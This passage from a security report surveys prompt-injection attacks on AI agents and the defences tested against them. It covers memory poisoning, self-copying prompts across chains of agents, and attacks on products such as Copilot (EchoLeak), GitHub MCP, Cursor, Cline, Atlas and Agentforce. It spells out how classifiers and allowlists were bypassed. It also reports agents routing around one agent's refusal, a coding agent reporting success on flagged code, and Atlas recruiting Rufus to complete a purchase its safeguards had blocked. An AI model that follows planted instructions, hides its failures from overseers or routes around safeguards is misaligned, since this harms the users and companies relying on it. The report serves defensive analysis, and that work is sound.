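### Write controls, source labels and expiry

The simplest way to control what enters memory is to rewrite a session before saving it. When Xu and colleagues had the agent summarize its input first, the share of harmful rules that reached memory fell from nearly 100% to between 61% and 64%. Every rule that survived the summary still controlled the agent. In the MemoryDojo test, Mem0, which extracts short facts, stored the planted text in 61% of runs, rising to 77% with the improved text. Summarizing removes some attacks by accident, but an attacker can write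 text that is more likely to survive it. Forcepoint proposes giving each new memory a risk score, then rejecting it, isolating it, marking it as untrusted or asking the user to confirm it. This targets the problem more directly, but ITPro's account includes no test of it.

Xu and colleagues also tested a form of source label. They stored the developer's rules separately from the user's preferences and told the model that the rules always take priority. The table shows how often the agent still chose the risky tool.

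| Framework and defence | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, separate stores only | 88.9% | 50.0% | 100% |
| LangChain, with the priority rule | 8.3% | 2.8% | 63.9% |
| LlamaIndex, separate stores only | 94.4% | 94.4% | 100% |
| LlamaIndex, with the priority rule | 5.6% | 58.3% | 100% |

The same defence nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5 mini but had no effect with Gemini 2.5 Flash in LlamaIndex. In many of the failures, the model had both the rule and the preference in its context and followed the preference. The model can disregard a label that no other software enforces. The label also records an entry's type but not its author, so if the memory system saves a stranger's claim as a user preference, the claim gets the same label as the user's own preferences. If the label kept the original source, such as "from an outside email", ordinary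 software could block the use of that entry for payments.

Expiry would limit how long a poisoned entry lasts. Yang and colleagues leave tests of defences to future work, but their results suggest that an expiry rule would also have to handle copies of the entry. When an agent acts on a poisoned memory, the memory system may save that action as a new entry, which then spreads the same instruction. With the improved text and A-MEM, agents retrieved only these later copies in 13% of the tasks where they retrieved poisoned memories, and retrieved copies together with the original in another 50%. If each copy starts with a fresh expiry date, the instruction could outlive the original indefinitely. To prevent this, each copy would need to inherit the date and source of the entry it came from, which the memory system can record only if it tracks which memories the agent was using when it acted.

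## Experiments with chains of agents

Many companies divide a job among several agents. An orchestrator plans the work, assigns parts of it to sub-agents that have their own tools and often run on cheaper models, and combines their reports. These reports usually don't include the web pages or emails they were based on. The orchestrator can therefore lose track of a claim's source within seconds, much as an agent that saves a claim to memory can lose track of its source over weeks.

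### One email and three agents

Suppose the company splits its payment agent into three. A reading agent opens incoming mail but can't change any records. An orchestrator takes the employee's request and assigns the work, and a finance agent holds the credential for the payment system. The employee asks the orchestrator to deal with the morning's mail, which includes the false notice about `acct_ATTACKER_999`.

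The reading agent summarizes the email fairly, reporting that the supplier has changed banks and wants the new account on file before the next payment. The orchestrator treats this summary as another agent's finding and asks the finance agent to make the change. The finance agent gets a clear request from the agent it works for and calls `update_payout_account`.

| Hop | What the receiver can authenticate | What the message leaves out |
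|---|---|---|
| Email to reading agent | At most, the mail domain that sent it | Whether the supplier wrote it |
| Reading agent to orchestrator | The reading agent | Which words came from the email |
| Orchestrator to finance agent | The orchestrator | That the account number came from an email at all |
| Finance agent to payment service | The finance agent's token | That an outsider chose the account |

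*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the finance agent is likely to comply because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them, and here another agent writes the prompt. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case in which a user authorizes an orchestrator only to summarize invoices. The orchestrator drops the read-only limit when it passes a planted request to a finance sub-agent, and the task ends in a payment made with a valid credential.

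In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) produced this loss of provenance in a working system of three agents. Each agent ran CaMeL, which plans its tool calls before it reads untrusted text. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and a planted database entry contained an instruction to send the data to an outside address as well. The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans because their planning models never saw the entry. But the orchestrator put the summarized data into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its planning model read the planted text as part of the request and added an email to the outside address.

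As a fix, Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, which gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. In the payment example, the orchestrator could tell the finance agent to store an attached account number, but the finance agent's planner would never read the attachment. This stops planted instructions from crossing between agents, though a false account number can still cross as data. The system records each value's origin, so a developer could add a rule that refuses values from email. The experiments used no such rules.

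### What a signature on a message proves

A company can have each agent sign its messages cryptographically. *PCM* (2026) lists the usual methods, such as certificates on connections and signed web requests, and points out that they prove who sent a message but not whether the sender's claims are true. In the payment example, the reading agent's signature on its summary and the orchestrator's signature on its request would both be valid.

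*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes the same limit in a defence that blocked every forged or unsigned instruction in its tests. If a legitimate agent signs content that an attacker wrote, the signature check correctly accepts it, and the planted instruction is then authenticated as coming from that agent. A separate check on the tool call may still stop the attack, unless the check doesn't cover that action or the misled agent can issue the token for it.

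Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, report a result that seems to contradict this. They attacked a six-agent system for analysing financial documents, using 50 attacks on each of 14 routes. On the four routes that ran through messages between agents, the average success rate was 31%. Planting instructions in one agent's output worked 36% of the time, imitating the format of a system message 34%, flooding the receiver with text 28%, and diverting a request to an agent outside the planned path 26%. The average fell to 2.8% when they added signatures and a record of each message's earlier contributors.

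The paper explains that planted text can't forge a valid signature. That would account for fewer successes by an attacker who alters messages between agents or impersonates an agent. But a content attacker has no access to the company's internal messages, and a misled agent signs its own output. The record of contributors may account for some of the drop in successful attacks, but the experiment didn't test it separately. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and each figure is the highest of the three. The paper's headline figure of 4.2% for the attack success rate with all its defences also looks wrong, because the rates in its table average about 3.2%.

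*PCM* proposes having software outside the agent log what happens, and attaching the supporting log records to each claim in a message. If an agent falsely reported that a payment had gone through, the receiver would find no matching record. For the supplier's notice, though, the log could confirm only that an email arrived and what it contained. Delegation tokens that record a chain of agents have a similar gap. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires every agent's authority to be traceable to a human grant, and in this case that authority would trace back to the employee, who did ask an agent to handle the mail.

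### Prompts that copy themselves, 2024

A planted instruction that fools the first agent reaches later agents only if the first one passes it on. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) wrote prompts instructing each agent to repeat the whole prompt to the next agent, abandon its own task, and take an action suited to its role. The prompts also included a running note in which agents could collect stolen data.

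The experiments used chains in which one agent read a document and others planned, summarized, edited and wrote the reply. The attacker could only plant text in an email, a PDF or a web page. For scams, malicious links and false content, an attack succeeded if the last agent gave the user the attacker's message without revealing the prompt. Theft was harder because a reading agent, a database agent and a coding agent each had to carry out part of the attack.

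When every agent could see the full message history, a prompt that copied itself had a success rate about 14% higher with GPT-4o and 209% higher with GPT-3.5 Turbo than a simpler prompt that didn't. When agents saw only part of the history, the self-copying prompt succeeded about 20% less often, and the simpler prompt struggled to get past the second agent. But in data theft with a shared history and more than three agents, the simpler prompt did about 8% better, probably because agents that had to repeat the text made more mistakes in the rest of the job. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) cite an overall success rate of more than 80% with GPT-4o in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*.

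Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of agents that talked in random pairs. They planted the prompt by replacing one agent's instructions, so this test measured how the prompt spread and not how an attacker would get it in. The prompt reached all 10 agents in an average of 4.7 rounds, and all 50 agents of a larger town in about 11. It spread this far only because it included text that got the agents' memory system to rate it as important. Without that text, it soon died out.

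Labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it reduced the success rate by only 5%, but no attack succeeded when the researchers also inserted a special symbol to mark text from agents. That result may not hold against other attacks, because the ones tested were handwritten. The symbol alone had also stopped every attack until Lee and Tiwari changed their prompt to disguise it, after which 76% succeeded.

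*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) studied prompts that copy themselves between people's email assistants. According to Triedman and colleagues, it simulated a company in which every email client had a language model with retrieval. A prompt planted in an email caused one assistant after another to pass on confidential data and the prompt itself. How well the prompt spread depended on the model and the retrieval method, since an assistant had to retrieve the email before it could copy the prompt. Cohen and colleagues also built a filter that compared each outgoing email with the earlier ones in its thread. Both studies showed that self-copying text was possible with the models of 2024, but they don't give rates for the models companies use now.

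### False error messages, 2025

Triedman and colleagues attacked three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, running GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 1.5 models. The attacker controlled one web page or file and wrote in it, as a false error message, that the file had to be run before anyone could read it. The reading agent reported the error, and the orchestrator told another agent to run the file in order to finish the user's job. A real attacker's file would have opened a connection that gave him control of the computer, but the researchers replaced that final step with a harmless signal.

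With AutoGen, the attack succeeded in 58–77% of trials, averaged over the models, when it came in a local file or when a web page led the system to download the file. It succeeded less often when the page itself contained the harmful code (19–22%) or showed its text only as an image (27–36%). The researchers tried only the file and download routes on the other two frameworks. On CrewAI, 53% of the file attacks and 58% of the download attacks succeeded. On MetaGPT, a little under half of the download attacks succeeded, but almost none of the file attacks did. GPT-4o never ran malicious code when the user asked for it directly, yet AutoGen systems built on GPT-4o ran the attacker's code in 58–97% of trials by the file and download routes and in 25–37% by the other two routes.

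According to the logs, a group of agents can bypass one member's refusal. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote it and another agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognized the danger and put warnings in the code, but it reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code.

Triedman and colleagues distinguish this attack from indirect prompt injection because three older injection templates almost never worked on the same systems. Their false error message is still an instruction planted in content, so it fits the usual definition. The message presents the harmful step as part of the job, and such wording also works better on single agents. They ran no baseline in which a single agent with all the tools received the same message, so we can't tell how much of the success rate was due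 to the chain.

### Strong orchestrators and cheap readers, 2026

Wang and Mannby (2026) compared the two arrangements in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*. They used the coding products Claude Code and Codex, with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as orchestrators and the cheaper Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra as sub-agents. The agents had to answer 180 questions about invented facts using a folder of files. The attacker could add forged records but couldn't remove the genuine one. Each forgery contained two clues that it was fake. Its date was earlier than that of the record it supposedly corrected, and its catalogue line was missing. The table shows how many of the 180 answers the forgeries changed from right to wrong.

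| Product and forgery | Strong model reads | Cheap model reads | Strong model delegates to cheap model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries together | 1 | 136 | 75 |
| Claude Code, notice of correction | 31 | not tested | 128 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 |
| Codex, several forgeries together | 99 | not tested | 122 |
| Codex, notice of correction | 172 | not tested | 180 |

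Delegating to a cheaper model made the system less reliable in every row. Delegating to a copy of the strong model didn't make it less reliable (the archivist's note caused 0 errors in Claude Code and 1 in Codex), so the reader's weakness mattered more than the handover. Wang and Mannby emphasize that the strong models made only 2 errors in 1,080 trials when they read for themselves, but that count leaves out the tests in which they did badly, such as Codex with the notice of correction. When the notice had no clues, Opus 5 got 175 answers wrong by itself and 173 when it delegated. A chain therefore does worse than a single strong model mainly when a forgery contains something a careful reader would notice.

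Omissions in Haiku's reports may help explain the disadvantage. When Opus 5 read the several forgeries itself, it pointed out the missing catalogue information in all 180 runs. Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96 of 180. Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in 21 of those 96 runs (22%), and in 54 of the 84 runs where the report left it out (64%). This is a correlation, and Wang and Mannby found no such pattern for the archivist's note. Even when the report mentioned the missing information, Opus 5 gave the wrong answer more often than when it read the original file.

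These errors were wrong answers to questions, not unauthorized tool calls, and every system resisted a plain planted instruction. But a wrong answer about an account number could be enough to make a payment agent send money to the wrong account. Two simple defences reduced the errors in a smaller test where 15 of 40 answers had been wrong. A checking step that required a quotation from the original record reduced them to 3, and a warning that the files might be unreliable reduced them to 1.

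Peters-Gill and colleagues tested planted instructions on current models by dividing AgentDojo's tools among several sub-agents. Without CaMeL, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, and 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Attacks succeeded more often against older models, at 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and 24.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Running CaMeL separately in each agent cut those two rates to about 0.5%. In every remaining success, untrusted text had reached another agent as an instruction, and Multi-CaMeL stopped all of these attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's attacks were fixed, so the GPT-5.5 result is little evidence that the model would resist an attacker who adapts.

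The protection makes agents less useful. On a separate set of industrial tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the drops were 13.4 points with CaMeL and another 0.85 with multi-CaMeL.

### Recruiting a stronger agent in ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage help-desk tickets and other internal work. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and send requests for help. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, used this feature to access data that the attacker's account couldn't open.

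The attacker did need an account. In the test AppOmni describes, Costello created a user who could submit tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. He planted a request in a new ticket's description to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into the new one, with the help of other agents if necessary. An administrator then asked an agent that categorizes tickets to handle it. That agent couldn't edit records, so the platform found one that could, and the second agent copied the restricted text to where the attacker could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, planted text led agents to give the attacker's account an administrator's role or to email data out of the company.

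By default, Now Assist agents act with the permissions of the user who starts the conversation, so both agents were acting as the administrator. The categorizing agent was weaker only because the developer had limited its tools, and it could get around that limit by recruiting an agent that didn't have it. The attacker used his own account only to submit the ticket and read the result. If a company turned incoming email into tickets, an outsider might be able to plant the same text without an account, but AppOmni doesn't describe a test of this.

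Three default settings made the attack possible. The platform's standard models supported discovering other agents, agents on the same channel joined the same team, and newly published agents were discoverable. ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such attacks, so it has an interest in publicizing them. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, lists the finding as risk research, not as an incident.

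AppOmni recommends dividing agents into small teams and requiring a person to approve each use of a powerful tool. Schneider, in *Every Component Passed Review*, similarly recommends preventing agents exposed to outsiders from instructing agents with high privileges. He bases this advice on an invented customer-service system, in which a triage agent reads customers' messages and can use ordinary internal requests to reach an agent that moves money.

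### More hops and more ways in

A longer chain gives a planted instruction more chances to fail. A summary may leave it out, a paraphrase may turn an order into a remark, and another agent may refuse to act on it. Suppose an instruction survives each hop with a probability of 80% (an invented figure). After three hops, the chance that it is still intact is

0.8³ ≈ 51%

A single agent with the same weakness would have followed the instruction 80% of the time, so on these numbers the chain is safer.

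But companies often build chains to read more sources. If three reading agents each covered a different source, and the attacker planted text in all three, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − 0.512)³, or about 88%, assuming the attempts were independent. The added sources would then have raised the attacker's chance of success by more than the added hops lowered it.

The survival rate is also unlikely to stay the same from one agent to the next. Wang and Mannby simulated a chain in which an attacker misled one agent, which then reported to a second agent that never saw the source. They tried five models as the second agent, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, and these repeated the error in 751 of 757 cases. If an instruction or false claim has an 80% chance of getting past the first agent and a 99% chance of getting past each of the next two, it has a 78% chance of getting past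 all three. Almost all of the protection then comes from the first agent.

A separate reviewer helps if it can see the original evidence. When Wang and Mannby gave the second agent the source as well as the report, it made no errors in 780 trials. In Schneider's invented system, by contrast, the supervisor logs an unauthorized account change as legitimate because every message followed the rules. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) found that later agents rarely repaired the damage, with recovery rates of at most 22%. Its attack success rates seem inconsistent, since it reports more than 60% for every type of attack but also puts one type 25 points below another that peaked at 72%.

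Whether a chain is more exposed than a single agent therefore depends partly on which agent it replaces. With several forgeries in Claude Code, the chain made 75 errors, far more than Opus 5 reading alone but far fewer than Haiku alone. A company may gain some protection by adding a strong orchestrator above a cheap agent, but it will probably lose some if it starts with a strong agent and hands the reading to a cheap one.

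### Which arrangements were weaker

A topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. No topology was the most vulnerable in every experiment. Lee and Tiwari's copying prompts worked better when all agents shared one history, because a prompt that one agent failed to repeat could still reach the next agent through that history.

Triedman and colleagues compared three arrangements in AutoGen: a fixed speaking order, a simple orchestrator, and an orchestrator that also kept a written plan. On one of the two most successful routes of attack, attacks succeeded most often against the fixed order, at 77% compared with 70% and 67% for the others. On the second route, they succeeded slightly more often against the simple orchestrator, at 64% compared with 58% for both of the others. It isn't certain which route was local files and which was downloads. The paper seems to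 have switched their averages, because the published averages for each route match the model-by-model results for the other.

The relationship between agents may matter as much as the layout. Wang and Mannby found that models accepted a false report in 102 of 120 trials when it came as a sub-agent's result, but accepted the same report in 18 of 39 trials when it came as a message from a peer. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) found that attempts to extract a secret from agents in a group chat mostly failed. One agent revealed the secret, but the other two didn't repeat it. In a system where a root agent directed sub-agents, one prompt failed in all five trials but worked in three of five when the attacker could repeat it up to 15 times. There were too few trials to compare the two systems.

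*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared a star, in which agents communicate through a central one, with a chain and a branching network. Each layout was the most vulnerable with some models. The differences shrank when the attacker accounted for how the system routed messages, so a layout that does well against a fixed attack may do so partly because the attacker didn't plan for its routing.

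## Attacks demonstrated on products, by type of target

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers built the agent they attacked or the environment it worked in. Security researchers also attack products companies sell, report the flaws to the vendor, and usually publish after giving the vendor time to respond. Their reports show what an outsider could reach through a particular product at a particular time. Two short tests from 2025 help explain why certain kinds of product keep appearing in these reports.

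### Two tests for a dangerous combination

The better-known test comes from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) by Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". He warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to content an attacker may have written, and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can write text that makes it fetch a secret and send it to them. The theft fails if any one of the three is missing.

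Displaying an image can be enough to leak data. If an agent can display an image from an address that it writes itself, it can put a password in the address. The browser then requests the image, and the server's owner finds the password in the log. Willison lists 14 earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025. He says vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took. That protects the data, but the model is still as likely to follow planted text.

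Willison's test covers data theft, so it can miss other kinds of harm. Suppose the company's payment agent reads supplier mail and updates supplier records but can't send anything outside the company. It passes the test, but a planted message could still get it to change the account for a payout from `acct_MERCHANT_001` to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. The company would lose money without leaking any data.

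Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on Willison's test, covers this case. It recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something that lasts, such as a file, a setting or an account record. The payment agent has all three properties because it reads strangers' mail, has access to the payment system and changes records there. Meta advises developers not to let such an agent act unless a person approves its actions or they provide another reliable check.

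Meta shows how a developer could remove each property from an email assistant. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no real data, or send mail only to known recipients unless the user approves the draft. None of these measures is completely secure. An attacker may have taken over a trusted sender's account, and a user may approve a draft without reading it, as Meta acknowledges.

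The rule also applies to a session, and Meta treats a new session with an empty context as a fresh start. An agent with stored memory may not get a fresh start, because its memory system can load a stranger's text from an earlier session. Meta also suggests that an agent could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any planted text from the web would still be in its context, so the developer would have to block harmful changes to those systems as well as outgoing messages.

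### Office assistants: EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions with passages from their mailboxes, files and Teams chats. Only employees can talk to it, but anyone can email an employee. Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs used email to take data from Copilot's context. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack got past a series of protections.

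1. The attacker sent the employee an email. He worded the instructions as if they were for her and never mentioned AI, and Microsoft's injection classifier let the message through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot retrieved part of the email. To make this likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on several subjects that employees ask about, such as leave and onboarding, and repeated the instructions in each section.
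3. The instructions led the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and write it into the address of an image.
4. Copilot normally removed outside links and images from its answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The employee's browser therefore tried to load the image without waiting for a click.
5. The browser accepted images only from an approved list of domains. A Teams service on that list would fetch any other address on request, so Microsoft's own server delivered the data to the attacker.

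The email also included an instruction to its reader never to mention it, so Copilot left the email out of its cited sources. Splitting a long document into passages can break up an attack, but every passage of this email had its own topic and its own copy of the instructions.

Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link, although she did have to use Copilot. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the flaw, likewise lists the attack as requiring no privileges or user interaction. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both considered it a serious threat to confidentiality, but Microsoft, unlike the database, also judged that a flaw in one component let the attacker reach resources under a different security authority, which explains much of the gap.

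According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and the researchers published in June. Microsoft said no customers were affected. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed no exploitation, and *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, states that the flaw was fixed before any harm occurred. Outsiders can't fully check this because Microsoft runs the service and holds its logs. Ravia adds that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no setting a customer's administrator could have changed would have stopped the attack. Aim Labs developed a product to block such attacks, so it had a commercial reason to stress that existing protections had failed.

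### Coding agents: from a public issue to a private repository

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, some public and some private. Anyone with an account can report a problem in a public repository by opening an issue. A developer can connect an agent to her GitHub account through an MCP server, which lets the agent work with every repository her token covers.

In May 2025, researchers at the Swiss company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on an agent using GitHub's official MCP server. They planted instructions in an issue in a public repository. Acting as the repository's owner, they then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched information from the owner's private repositories, and included it in a proposed change to the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of the private projects, the owner's salary and his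 plan to move to South America. These details belonged to a demonstration account.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) explains that GitHub can't solve this by repairing the server, because every tool worked as intended. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes the problem the same way. The data also left through an ordinary feature of the product, so a vendor couldn't simply block that route, as vendors did with the image-based leaks in Willison's list.

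By default, Claude Desktop, the application used in the test, asks the user to confirm each tool call. Invariant Labs warns that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop reviewing the calls. It recommends software that blocks any call naming a different repository from the one named earlier in the session. Under this rule, the agent in the demonstration could have read the issue but not the private repositories. A developer whose job involves two repositories would have to open separate sessions or relax the rule.

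### Coding agents: an approved command in Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with an agent that can run commands on the programmer's computer. In one mode, the agent runs commands from an approved list without asking the user. This is capability gating, and it failed because the check missed several commands built into the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Cursor ran these without checking the list or asking the user.

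A planted instruction could make the agent change environment variables, which are settings that other programs read. Git uses one of these variables to choose the program that displays its output. The agent could set that variable to the attacker's program without the programmer being asked to approve the change. If the agent later ran `git branch`, a normally harmless command that lists versions of a project, Git would run the attacker's program to display the list.

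The programmer could read that last command carefully and find nothing wrong with it. Software that checked the command and its arguments would also pass it, because the harmful value was in a setting the agent had changed earlier. A check on commands therefore has to cover the environment they run in, unless that environment is reset each time.

In *Cursor Allowlist Bypass (CVE-2026-22708)*, danusminimus, the researcher who found the flaw, describes versions of the attack that ran the attacker's code without the user's approval, even when the allowlist was empty. He reported the flaw in August 2025, and Cursor released a fix in January 2026. NIST's *CVE-2026-22708* gives GitHub's severity score of 7.2 out of 10 and lists version 2.3 as the fix. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708*, CISA listed no exploitation in January 2026.

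The security company HiddenLayer published another way around Cursor's approved list in November 2025. Cursor describes the list as "best-effort" and says bypasses are possible, so it is not a firm limit on what a misled agent can do.

### Coding agents: an unauthorized release of Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent that programmers install on their own computers. In December 2025, its maintainers added a second agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the issues people opened on GitHub. Khan (2026) reports in *Clinejection* that until 9 February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account could have used this second agent to take over Cline's official releases.

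The sorting agent did not have the credentials for publishing releases, but it could run commands and shared a cache with the job that did. A cache stores files so that later jobs don't have to download them again. Snyk, a security company, describes an attack that starts with instructions in an issue's title. These lead the agent to install software from the attacker's copy of the project. That software fills the cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk, which pushes out the genuine files, and puts altered files in their place. When the nightly release job loads the altered files, the attacker's code copies the job's credentials.

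On 17 February, somebody used a valid token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed OpenClaw, a different agent, on users' computers without asking. Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious, withdrew the release and revoked the token the same day, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. The release was available for about eight hours.

It isn't certain that the attacker got the token by this route. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the first step to an issue with planted instructions in its title, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the token was stolen. The attacker could have learned the method from Khan's report eight days earlier or found it independently, since the dates fit both explanations. If the attacker had already copied the token,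 removing the sorting agent wouldn't have prevented its use.

The incident also shows that the formula Reachable(p) is incomplete, because it counts only the records covered by the agent's own credential. The sorting agent had no permission to publish anything itself. To know what an outsider can reach through an agent, an operator also has to trace what other programs do with the files the agent can change.

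Attackers can also plant text in documentation. Willison describes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Google's Antigravity code editor in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. A web page that looked like a guide to connecting two services contained instructions, in letters one pixel high, that led Google's Gemini model to collect credentials and code from the programmer's files and send them out through a browser.

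### Browser agents: a message to every contact

A browser agent works in the user's browser, where the user may be logged in to email, a bank and several shops. Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which normally stops one website from interfering with another. But an agent can read one site and then act as the user on a second, so text on the first site can affect what happens on the second without violating the policy.

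At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the company Zenity presented attacks on browser agents from five companies. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes one against Atlas, OpenAI's browser. The researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link posted on X. The page contained hidden instructions for the agent to open WhatsApp in the browser, where the user was already logged in, and send every contact the same invitation to sign up for the newsletter. WhatsApp's encryption still worked, and its servers received ordinary messages from a logged-in user.

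Atlas's filters checked only for threats in English, so the researchers apparently wrote in another language. They also mixed their instructions with the user's real request and told the agent that it was in a test environment with imaginary WhatsApp users. This last claim misled the agent about the consequences of its action, which a filter for forbidden orders might not catch.

The attack also weakens one of the protections in Meta's email example, which is to let the assistant read messages only from close friends. The assistant would accept this message because it comes from a friend's account. To spread further, the message would need to reach contacts who also let an agent follow the link, and the report gives no estimate of how far it could spread.

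Zenity told OpenAI about its findings in January 2026, and OpenAI says it strengthened Atlas's protections earlier that year. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* describes other demonstrations. In one, a calendar invitation led Perplexity's Comet browser to take over a computer in about five seconds, through a flaw that Perplexity has fixed. Comet could also steal the passwords from a user's password manager, and Gemini in Chrome deleted rented servers on Amazon's cloud.

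The press accounts disagree about which browser did best. Gulf News reports that the researchers found Atlas's protections the most robust, while SC Media says only Chrome with Gemini did well. The two may have used different standards. SC Media notes that it was hard to make Gemini open a malicious address or touch local files, and that Google patched everything Zenity reported. The other companies said they couldn't reproduce some flaws, already knew about them, or didn't consider them worth fixing. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that vendors also responded very differently when LayerX led six browser agents to leak credentials.

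Some attacks on browser agents come from other browser extensions rather than planted content. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, an extension that can read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The extension started some built-in tasks when it detected a click but didn't check whether the user had made it, so another extension could fake the click. The attacker has to get their own code installed in the browser, which a content attacker can't do, and the developer can fix the flaw with ordinary code that rejects fake clicks.

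### Customer records: a public sales form

Companies use Salesforce to keep records of their customers and potential customers. Many put a form on their website for people who want to hear from a salesperson, and Salesforce turns each submission into a record called a lead. Anyone can therefore use the form to write a record that an employee or an agent will later read.

In September 2025, Noma Security published ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce agents. The researchers put instructions in the description field of a web form for sales leads, which accepts long text. When an employee asked the agent to deal with the new lead, the agent read the instructions, collected details of other leads from the company's records, and put them into the address of an image. Salesforce allowed images only from trusted domains, but one domain on its list had expired. The researchers bought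 it for about five dollars and received the data there. Salesforce took back the domain and restricted the addresses to which its agents could send data.

The data left by almost the same route as in EchoLeak, but the attacker had a more dependable way to get text to the agent. The attacker on Copilot had to make a search return his email, whereas text submitted through a sales form goes directly into a record that an employee has a reason to process. ServiceNow's ticket agents had a similar weakness. A company can't close such a form to strangers without defeating the form's purpose, but it can stop an agent that is reading one new lead from opening the records of all the other leads.

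### Agents that spend money

A content attacker who wants money doesn't always need a way to send data out, because an agent with a payment tool can pay him directly. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found text on public websites meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. When Zscaler tested 26 models in July 2026, four made a fraudulent payment. That share, about 15%, depends on which models Zscaler picked and isn't the chance that an attack succeeds. A company that uses one of the four faces a much higher risk than the average suggests.

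Zenity showed with Atlas that a second agent can undo a safeguard. The researchers led Atlas to add a delivery address and a tablet to a basket on a logged-in Amazon account. OpenAI's protections stopped Atlas from completing the purchase. Atlas then asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to complete it, and Rufus did. Gulf News says Rufus needed no planted text because the request came from a logged-in customer's browser. SC Media describes a variant in which Atlas ordered something cheap and got Rufus to replace it with an Xbox.

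OpenAI's control applied to the agent's own click on the purchase button, but the authority to buy came from the Amazon account. If Amazon had asked the customer to confirm every purchase through a separate channel, such as her phone, that check would have covered both agents.

*Whispers of Wealth*, a paper from January 2026, describes two attacks on a shopping agent built on Google's Agent Payments Protocol. One used planted text to change how the agent ranked products, and the other extracted sensitive user data. Under the protocol, the parties sign digital mandates that record what the user has authorized the agent to buy. A signed mandate can prove that the user approved a particular purchase, but not that the agent chose the product on its merits.

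This attack does less damage than changing a payout account, since the customer gets a real product at a price she agreed to. But it is harder to detect, because she may never learn that the agent would otherwise have recommended a different one.

### Personal assistants: a web page and ordinary software flaws

Meta's Muse assistant works across the accounts and services a user connects to it. Each user's assistant runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer separated from everyone else's. Meta kept login details out of the agent's reach and used a service called Sentinel to monitor outgoing traffic. In November 2026, the security company NebuSec published an attack that began with a web page and bypassed these protections. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* describes the stages of the attack.

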